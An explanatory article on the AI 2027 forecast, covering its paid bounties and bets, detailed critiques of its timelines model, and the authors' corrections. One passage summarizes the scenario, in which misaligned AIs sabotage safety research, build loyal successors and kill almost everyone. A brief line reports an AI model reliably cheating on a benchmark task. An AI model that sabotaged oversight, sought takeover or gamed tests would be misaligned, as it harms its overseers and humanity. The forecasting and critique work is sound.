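# The AI 2027 bounties: paid critiques, alternative scenarios and the authors' responses

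## What was AI 2027, and what did its authors offer to pay for?

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. It describes, month by month from mid-2025, how AI systems might overtake people at every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2027, and how companies and governments might react. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it online on April 3, 2025, with five research supplements. The authors offered to pay anyone who found an error, persuaded them to change their minds on something important or wrote a good alternative scenario. They also offered to bet against people who disagreed with them.

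*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relied partly on its authors' forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter scenario that anticipated American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialized in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts so that people would want to read them. Lifland recounted the project's history in August 2026 on episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He had written a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and the team rewrote it several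 times. The text also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants acted out the arrival of advanced AI.

### The story and the supplements

The story centers on OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. By early 2026, its AI agents let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone, and through that year the agents mostly get better at writing code. In early 2027, when coding is almost fully automated, China steals the company's best model. OpenBrain's AIs then take over more and more of the work of designing better AIs, and within about a year they go from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

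They are also misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending, the committee chooses to continue, the AIs build successors loyal to themselves, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works, and humans stay in control.

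The authors thought the race ending more likely. They added the other ending to show what success might look like and because, as Lifland told AXRP, a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on a delay of two or three months being enough to solve alignment, but could not come up with one whose geopolitics they believed.

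Lifland said the aim was a story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large questions (timing, whether the AIs are misaligned, and how far the government gets involved), but much of the detail was bound to be improbable. For example, he recalled giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs end up with. The authors would therefore not dispute a critique that showed only that some event in the story is unlikely.

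The supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence), the goals AIs might have, and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that they turned the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution." This describes some supplements better than others. According to Lifland, the team used the computing forecast almost directly in the story and took the AIs' goals from the supplement on goals. The takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones. But the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, and those two supplements mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. A critic could therefore find a serious fault in the timelines model without undermining most of the authors' reasons for the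 story's dates.

### What the timelines model forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed to the forecast. Nikola Jurkovic was not an author of the AI 2027 scenario itself. Loosely, a superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The stricter formal definition requires the company to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. It covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

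To gauge how far off this was, Lifland and Jurkovic used a measure called the time horizon, from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the AI completes at a set success rate. Their starting point was Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

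The doubling time is how long that horizon takes to double. METR's data gave about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but only three and a half months from 2024 onward, based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on four and a half months. At that steady pace, a 15-minute horizon grows to an hour after nine months and to a full working day of eight hours after not quite two years. Estimating a date for the superhuman coder also requires judging how long a horizon such a coder needs and whether the doublings keep the same pace or speed up. Critics challenged both judgments.

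### Why the title says 2027

A forecast of this kind assigns probabilities to many years, but it can be summarized by a single date, such as its median or mode. The median is the date with even odds of arrival before or after it, and the mode is the single most likely date. For AI milestones, the mode tends to be earlier than the median, because a milestone can be only a few years early but decades late. Those late possibilities make the median later without making any one late year especially likely.

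The AI Futures Project made the same point more concretely a few weeks after publication, in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would slow AI down. A scenario made of likely events leaves out all three, yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%. AI therefore progresses faster in the most probable single story than the authors expect it to in reality.

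The authors' mode was 2027, meaning they thought it the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project set these out in early 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028. Lifland's medians were 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Both versions of his timelines model had given earlier dates for the coder, 2027 and 2028, but he chose a later one partly because he thought the model might be poor. For the coder, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033.

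The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2022 until February 2025, two months before publication, when he moved his forecast to 2028, mainly because the work on the timelines supplement persuaded him. The scenario's dates didn't change. Alexander acknowledged this at the launch, subtitling Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggesting that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures.

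In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic on the forum LessWrong called the title "very odd", given that the authors did not expect a superhuman coder by then, and said that events would discredit their warning just before people needed it. One of the scenario's authors replied that all of them had a modal year of roughly 2027 and gave at least about a 20% chance to a superhuman coder by then, with Kokotajlo close to 50%. The author added that changing the date would have been a lot of work and that 2027 seemed about as defensible as 2028. But the author sympathized with the worry about credibility and said they perhaps should have lengthened the story.

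The critic had a point about how people would read the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues had explained at publication that it showed "something like our mode", but in a footnote. On November 22, 2025, they added a note to the foreword of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website, saying that they did not know exactly when general AI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat longer. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, still compared the old mode with newer medians or median-based estimates, and reported that the forecast had moved back further than it had. The AI Futures Project objected, but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

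### The bets and bounties program

The authors announced their offer on the site's information page, AI Futures Project's *About Us*. It had four parts:

- $100 to anyone who found an error in their work.
- At least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, to the point that they "would have written the scenario substantially differently."
- A bet, on terms to be agreed, with anyone who disagreed about a forecast.
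- $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario.

For the last of these, they listed three earlier scenarios that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *A History of The Future*. The page mentions no judge, deadline or cap on the total. It links to further information, but a public copy of any fuller terms is hard to find. The wording left most decisions to the authors, because only they could say whether they had changed their minds, or what they would have written if they had.

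The $100 was a flat rate, whether the error was a wrong date in a footnote or a bug that moved a forecast by a year. The $250 depended on the story, so a critic could discredit the timelines model and still not earn it if the authors held to 2027 for other reasons. The authors could also pay more, and later gave $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, two critics of that model. The scenario prize was by far the largest and did not require the writer to convince the authors of anything. A well-made story in which AI stalls could earn the full $2,500 even though the authors thought AI would not stall.

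The foreword to the AI Futures Project's website describes this prize as "thousands in prizes to the best alternative scenarios", which sounds more like a contest. Further on, the authors invited readers to branch off from the story wherever they thought it first went wrong. The authors considered the forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because up to then they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The tabletop exercise that the AI Futures Project runs for outsiders begins in April 2027, just after a superhuman coder is built, because that is the last point where the story felt to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction."

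Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to pay for disagreement partly because, they said, hardly anyone had written out a plausible path to superintelligence from start to finish. They wanted more such work, "especially from people who disagree with us." Lifland told AXRP that a concrete story lets others point to the step they do not believe. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hoped that the scenario would at least get unpersuaded readers to be specific about why they disagreed. The AI Futures Project also argued that if the authors made definite predictions and their critics put their objections on record, people could check years later who had been right.

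### The first two bets

Many skeptics accepted the invitation to bet. When the AI Futures Project published its first round-up of reactions, a few weeks after the launch, it had confirmed two bets and was still working through many other offers.

Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, is the judge. Betting against Basch makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of reaching the milestone by then above one half. Kokotajlo's median forecast was early 2028, which put his estimate slightly above one half. Lifland's median was 2030, so by his own forecast he should have expected to lose money on his side of the bet.

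The other bet, with the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, concerns the scenario as a whole. Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would be less accurate than Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. If AI 2027 is at least as accurate as of April 2028, the authors get $800; if not, Kulveit gets $100. The judges will be some subset of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the AI commentator Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time.

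On those terms Kulveit is risking $800 to win $100, which makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure of winning. The authors come out ahead on average if their chance is better than one in nine. Yet the round-up's writer, who disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet, called the 8:1 odds "criminal" and thought the team was "basically giving money away to Jan." Either the writer thought the new scenario had very little chance against the old one, or the two sums are reversed in the post.

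Most of the proposed bets depended on whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028. The authors would get bored of making the same bet repeatedly, so they wanted conditional bets instead, about what else would happen if AI did start improving itself by then.

As of December 2026, neither bet has reached its date. Basch could lose early if a superhuman coder arrived before the end of 2028, but in mid-2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still placed the full automation of coding in the future, and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding about twice as fast.

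## Was the timelines model's reasoning sound?

On June 19, 2025, eleven weeks after AI 2027 appeared, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of its timelines model, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It objected more to the model's structure than to particular numbers, arguing that the authors had barely justified the structure and had hardly tested it against past data. titotal had first meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He and Kokotajlo then replied in a comment, and the AI Futures Project published a point-by-point answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. The authors admitted several mistakes but rejected most of the criticism.

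### How the model worked

The supplement contains two models, and both run thousands of simulations. Each simulation draws its values at random from ranges the forecasters chose, and the distribution of the results is the forecast.

The simpler model, called time-horizon extension, projects the 15-minute starting horizon forward until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about how long that is. Lifland's median was 10 working years of 2,000 hours each, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised his estimate because METR's tasks are tidier than a company's and the people METR timed were often new to the material. Jurkovic's median was about a month and a half. He pointed out that METR's human testers would themselves score a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

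Each simulation then uses a doubling time (4.5 months in the median case, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9) and a shape of growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the other 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model adds about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AIs than they have released. Finally, it shortens the estimated time to account for AI's help with AI research. Lifland estimated that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times.

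Lifland put more weight on the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research engineering tasks. From then on the time horizon grows as in the simpler model, but only until AIs can handle clearly specified projects that take a person a few weeks. The forecasters then added time for everything such projects leave out. Their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

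| Step after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost, higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for the FutureSearch forecasters, so people using the same structure could differ by more than a factor of two. Nobody could check who was closer, because the necessary tests did not exist. titotal declined to judge most of these estimates but found an inconsistency in Lifland's estimate for the codebase step. Lifland had assumed that the horizon would be doubling every three months, but in his own superexponential simulations the doubling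 time would by then have fallen to just over one month. The AI Futures Project replied that this "might be true."

### A curve that reaches infinity

The supplement described superexponential growth in a sentence and gave no equation. titotal worked one out. Call the first doubling time T, and let each doubling take a fraction r of the time of the one before. The first doubling takes T, the second rT, the third r²T, and so on. Together, n doublings take

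T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches T/(1 − r) but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. In the model, T is 4.5 months and r is 0.9, which puts the limit at 45 months, or around the start of 2029. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula gave a complex number, because it has no meaningful answer beyond the limit.

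T/(1 − r) includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. An illustration that leaves out AI's help with research shows how much this matters. Lifland's 10 working years are 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before.

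If today's AIs could manage only tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, they would need about 36 more doublings. Those would add more than 13 years with a constant doubling time but only eight months on the superexponential curve, where the total would still be under 45 months. The curve also reduces the effect of Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the target. Their medians differ almost 80-fold, which makes a difference of 28 months with a constant doubling time but less than eight on the superexponential curve.

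Peter Johnson had found the problem before titotal wrote about it, by running the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2035, but the most likely date hardly changed. Johnson argued that the superexponential simulations, which made up 40% to 45% of the total, produced nearly all the early dates and so largely determined the median too. Lifland first replied that eight years was a big difference. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low, and said he had in effect tied the superexponential settings to the current horizon.

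In December the AI Futures Project developed this into a defense, arguing that doublings get faster because AIs become more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If we run the 10% rule backward from 15 minutes, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond objection well because it removes the absurd result while keeping the curve.

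However, it doesn't make the forecast any less fragile. With r at 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the present doubling time. METR's two figures for that time, 7 months and 3.5 months, give 70 and 35 months. If each doubling took only 5% less time, a 4.5-month start would give 90 months instead of 45. Lifland and Jurkovic let the doubling time vary between simulations but used exactly 10% in all the superexponential ones, which titotal called "crazy" for such an influential number. Lifland had added a range for it in his May update to the model.

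### Why would each doubling be easier than the last?

The superexponential curve needs some justification besides the most obvious reason to expect accelerating growth, which is that better AIs help to build better AIs. The model already accounts for that help separately in every simulation, so even the "exponential" ones speed up over time.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons. One was that METR's measured doubling time had recently shortened. The other was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They doubted that this would carry over to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

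titotal thought both reasons weak. METR itself had warned that the recent speed-up could be a one-time gain from training AIs to act as agents, and even a lasting one might just mean a faster exponential. As for long tasks, AIs learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are many more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones, so longer tasks might get harder for them. Johnson added that the authors risked counting the same evidence twice. If AI was already speeding up research, as they assumed, that alone could explain METR's shorter doubling time, which then could not also support a separate superexponential effect.

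Lifland and Jurkovic also noted in a footnote that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign of accelerating progress. But as titotal explained, it counts against that conclusion, because shrinking delays make the released models seem to improve faster than the technology behind them. The authors withdrew the argument.

By December the AI Futures Project agreed that its original thinking had been underdeveloped and that the recent data were not strong evidence. But it concluded, now on the basis of two conceptual arguments, that Lifland should have given superexponential growth more than 45% weight.

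The first of these is about AIs that are better than humans at tasks of every length. If an AI can do at least 80% of the tasks people can do, however long those take a person, its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is built, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. METR had made the same argument in its paper. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned it only in a footnote and doubted it, because an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people. The December reply treats that outcome as possible but less likely than a success rate that rises with task length or levels off above 80%.

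titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since taken literally it seems to involve tasks that would take a person forever. That misses what the authors meant. The AI only has to match people at whatever people can do, and it gets more time for longer tasks, just as they do. The AI Futures Project thinks some of the disagreement comes from critics who see a time horizon as a measure of how hard a task is in itself. On that view no AI would ever have an infinite horizon, because some problems would always be too hard for it.

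Still, the argument does little to establish when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay close to exponential from 15 minutes to 10 years and accelerate only afterward, in which case the superhuman coder would arrive on the slower schedule. The authors admit this is conceivable, but their best guess is that there would be no such abrupt change and that the acceleration would show earlier.

Their other argument is meant to bear on timing. Very short tasks depend mostly on specialized knowledge, and being good at one kind helps little with another. Long projects depend on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Workers use these skills repeatedly at every level of a project, and the skills carry over to other projects. An AI that improves at them should therefore improve at many long tasks at once, and should find it easier to go from 1,000-year tasks to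 2,000-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

titotal had questioned this kind of reasoning in a reply to the authors' first comment. On the model's median settings, an AI's horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. What could make an AI so much more reliable in that time? Five weeks bring little new computing power or data, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research elsewhere. A person facing a very long task might spend years studying for it, but for an AI that would mean new training and in effect a new model. The authors' answer about general skills explains why the jump might be small, but it doesn't identify what would produce it so quickly.

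To quantify the argument, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be before checking what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates for hours and weeks implied that each doubling takes about 0.93 times as much progress as the one before, and those for weeks and years implied about 0.7. By his estimates, the original model's constant 0.9 was too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He expected substantial acceleration only once horizons reached weeks or months, and stressed that his intuitions were not strong evidence.

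These numbers support titotal more than the December reply suggests. The original simulations applied the 10% rule from 15 minutes onward, far below the range where Lifland expected it to matter much. Jurkovic's target was a month and a half, so by Lifland's intuitions, much of the growth toward it would happen before the main effect began. Lifland's May 2025 update partly fixed this by making 25% of the simulations superexponential from the start and most of the rest superexponential from some longer horizon. titotal saw no reason for such a delay, but it follows from the authors' view that their case is stronger for longer tasks. For their next model, they went back to a constant factor, with a median of 0.92, because they had found nothing better that was equally simple.

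### Two curves through the same data

The conceptual arguments could not settle which curve was right, and METR's 11 measurements were too few to settle it either. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the superexponential curve, with an initial doubling time of 4.6 months and each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The second, which titotal named "quadexp", also accelerates but never reaches infinity. Both fit the measurements almost equally well, and better than the curves the authors had used. But by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite horizon, while quadexp gives a horizon of only a few months.

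This difference affects the arrival of a superhuman coder less than it seems to. A few months is already longer than the month and a half that Jurkovic thought sufficient. The quadexp curve reaches his target in mid-2029 and Lifland's 10 years in mid-2031. The choice of curve therefore matters most to people who think the target is high.

titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, to show how many stories a modeler could tell. METR's steady long-term trend reaches Jurkovic's target in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A curve that levels off at 10 hours never reaches either. The authors' own superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median settings and AI's help with research included, gets to his target in mid-2026. That proved too early, partly because of a bug in how the code handled AI's help.

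The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. In their first reply, they had already called their choice of function "fairly arbitrary", though Lifland found the quadexp curve less plausible. The AI Futures Project also argued that the measurements were too few and too noisy to count for or against superexponential growth. That is a fair reading of the data, but it means that the shape of the curve, and therefore much of the simpler model's forecast, depends on the authors' judgment about how AI skills develop.

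### The RE-Bench forecast

When critics criticized the time-horizon model, the authors sometimes replied that they preferred their benchmarks-and-gaps model, which depends less on the shape of the curve. titotal agreed about the curve but thought the benchmarks-and-gaps model was worse in many ways, starting with its use of RE-Bench.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. They left out one because AIs could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The best AI score was about 0.6, close to what a typical human tester achieved in eight hours. They set the target at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. To estimate when AIs would reach it, they fitted a logistic curve to past scores. This S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling.

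The curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed one of about 2.0, fitted the rest of the curve, and found that AIs would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026. They said that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from about 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, as titotal pointed out, AIs would never reach 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data too, the curve came out almost flat already, as if AIs had nearly stopped improving.

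titotal didn't believe that result either, and the authors were right to reject it. It implied a maximum of about 0.5, when METR's own reference solutions scored 1.0. Some guess was unavoidable. Still, 2.0 was a generous one, because METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores, which Lifland and Jurkovic themselves averaged, came to 1.67.

The fitted curve never entered the simulations. The code contained no RE-Bench data, only a range of dates each forecaster had chosen. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first called the supplement's presentation of the curve its clearest falsehood, believing that the chosen dates were not disclosed. A table in the supplement did list them. titotal corrected the post and apologized for using the word "falsehood",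 but maintained that readers would think the fitted curve fed into the model.

The AI Futures Project answered that a careful reader could tell that the curve had not produced the forecasters' dates, since the two forecasters gave different dates and a single curve could not have produced both. It nevertheless added a sentence saying that the dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the fit. Lifland had widened the range because he thought the curve left out too much uncertainty, which is a sensible reason to depart from it. Jurkovic's dates are harder to explain, because his range starts and ends earlier than the curve's even though, according to the supplement, the curve probably makes progress look slightly too fast.

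titotal also asked why the model needed RE-Bench at all. METR's time horizons were available for AIs that already existed. By starting from a future RE-Bench score instead, the forecasters had to guess what the horizon, the doubling time and AI's help with research would be on that later date. They put the doubling time at about three months, down from 4.5, and used the same estimate in the exponential simulations, where by definition it should not have changed.

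The authors mostly accepted this criticism. They explained that the RE-Bench step was left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons, and that they had been short of time. They also said that the shorter doubling time made little difference, because time horizons played only a small part in benchmarks and gaps. That is hard to reconcile with Lifland's own estimates, in which the move to longer tasks took 18 of the 43 months and was the largest single step. The model they released on December 31, 2025 has no RE-Bench step. It follows the time horizon throughout and lets users add one further gap at the end.

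## Which mistakes were corrected, and how far did the forecast move?

The most consequential error that titotal exposed was in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research. Fixing it alone pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. titotal found the symptom by running the model backward, which the authors had not done before publication, and the authors later found the cause.

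### A multiplier below one

The model speeds up research on algorithms by a progress multiplier. In the median case, this starts at about 1.1 in early 2025, meaning AI makes the research 10% faster, and rises to Lifland's 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. A formula gives the values in between and can also give values for years before 2025. Such a backcast should roughly match what happened.

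titotal's backcast gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, this means that the AI tools of 2022 made research much slower than it would have been without them. It also contradicted the supplement, where Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. titotal calculated that the formula could give 1 for 2022 and 1.1 for 2025 only if the multiplier for a superhuman coder were 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up at all. The simpler explanation was that the formula was bad.

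Let p be the share of the way from early 2025 to the superhuman coder, so that p is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. With Lifland's numbers, the published code calculated

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^p.

At the halfway point, this gives a multiplier of 3.06, the square root of 1.1 × 8.5. Before 2025, p is negative, and the multiplier shrinks toward zero further back in time. If the superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away, roughly the model's median, the multiplier is already below 1 three months before the starting date.

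Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the multiplier above 1:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^p.

Halfway, this gives 1 plus the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 1.87. Extended backward, the value approaches 1 but never falls below it. He reasoned that doubling a speed-up takes about the same amount of progress whatever its size, so going from 5% to 10% is about as hard as going from 50% to 100%.

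The model averages the multiplier with a constant 1 for computing power, which AI's help doesn't increase. At the halfway point, the published code therefore had AI progressing about 2.0 times as fast as in 2024, instead of the roughly 1.4 times Lifland had intended, so the simulations went through their middle years too quickly.

The supplement described the calculation too loosely to prove which formula Lifland had intended. But the code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would have been a strange choice if he had wanted the formula the code used. He took responsibility for the bug and said it was simple enough that he should have caught it.

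### What the fix did to the backcasts

To test the corrected formula, the AI Futures Project had six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, estimate how much past AI models had sped up research. The formula's backcast came close to their estimates. This was an easy test to pass, because the team had set the multiplier at 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the new formula cannot go below 1, so every earlier value had to fall between 1 and 1.09.

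Fixing the bug had mixed results on a harder test, matching METR's measured time horizons. Before the fix, the exponential curve fit past horizons tolerably and the superexponential curve fit them poorly. Afterward, the superexponential curve fit well, while the exponential curve fit the measurements from 2024 onward better but missed the three earliest by more.

The exponential curve got worse because its 4.5-month doubling time is much shorter than METR's long-term seven months, so running it backward shrinks the horizon too fast. The bug had hidden this by slowing down past research, which stretched each doubling over more calendar time. The authors were not surprised, since they had chosen a faster pace than the historical one. They also gave the early measurements less weight, partly because METR had used a separate set of very short tasks for the oldest models. A two-second horizon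 for GPT-3 seemed wrong to them, since they intuitively expected it to be close to zero.

The forecasters called the superexponential curve's good fit largely luck, because they had never run this test before publishing. If they had, they would have found the bug. The fit after the correction is some evidence for the curve, but other curves also fit the same few points.

### The disputed graph

In a note on the AI 2027 website, the authors explained why they forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027. The note included a graph of METR's measurements with a steep curve through them. The authors also used versions of the graph to comment on new AI models. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest models had landed on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo wrote that it was much too early to tell, but that the new data seemed consistent with AI 2027's "controversial superexponential prediction."

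titotal questioned members of the team about the curve for a few weeks, and Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse.

The AI Futures Project explained in December that the curve was a simplified sketch of the path in the story. The curve included a crude 15% allowance for AI's help with research, which it otherwise left out. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real trajectory from the model but ran out of time before the launch.

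By then the team had found a separate bug in the sketch. Its code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier than the last, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 10 seconds goes to 100 seconds, then to 10,000 seconds (under three hours), then to 100 million seconds (more than three years). The 15% rule therefore applied only a few times over the whole range. titotal had noticed that on the published curve, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and going from 16 to about 30 seconds took a year, a much bigger drop than 15%.

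The authors apologized for the bug and agreed that they should have used a real trajectory or labeled the sketch clearly, but they thought titotal exaggerated the harm. The sketch showed longer horizons for 2025 than the typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. New AI systems that kept up with the sketch were therefore ahead of that simulation. The authors wrote that they had "understated" their case, because a graph of the real trajectory would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines.

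This is right about speed, but it gives less support to Kokotajlo's remark, which was about the superexponential shape. The AI Futures Project admitted that the new points were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling. Readers had also been judging the forecast by how well new points fit a line that the forecast had not produced, which would have been a problem whichever side the error favored.

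The team corrected the graph and the text around it. It also added a disclaimer to the supplement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment." In June, Lifland had hesitated to add one because he feared that some readers would dismiss the forecast as useless, though he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning.

### From August 2027 to November 2029

When Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied to titotal in June 2025, they wrote that the critique was not strong enough to overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, "nor to significantly move our overall median." They had not yet looked closely at titotal's section on AI's help with research, which contained the backcast, and they thought the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. Lifland later edited the comment to say that a significant shift was plausible.

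The same comment announced titotal's $500 payment and gave three reasons for it: the unrepresentative graph, the mistaken argument about release delays, and the mismatch between the RE-Bench dates and the time-horizon trend. The authors paid titotal five times the listed rate before they recognized the critique's most important point.

In December the AI Futures Project calculated the total effect of the corrections on the time-horizon method's forecast. With Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The median wait from publication in April 2025 almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. The total includes a few improvements the team had thought of on its own, but it said these had a relatively small effect.

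Much of this shift came before titotal published anything. Lifland had revised the model in May and put the new version on the website on June 8. He later apologized for not announcing it. By the time he replied to titotal, the two methods' medians were already 2029 and 2030, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was 25% to 40% under them. Johnson's criticisms therefore probably account for a large part of the total, although titotal's critique got far more attention. Subtracting the nine months from the bug would not reliably give the rest, because the AI Futures Project measured the bug's effect on the original model.

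The AI Futures Project argued that corrections of this size are normal in such a young field. Its example was an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which fixing some key inputs moves the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. The comparison is fair, but it also suggests that the exact output of any such model deserves little weight. The authors' more modest claim, that 2027 was plausible, still holds. If one accepts the rest of the model, a 30% chance is still high for something so important.

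### A new model and a new milestone

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that covers both timelines and takeoff. The new model accounts for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement to algorithms takes more research than the last. It produced later dates overall than the April 2025 model, even though the authors now put more weight on superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that critics contributed to the redesign, but the redesign also more broadly rebuilt how the model treats automation.

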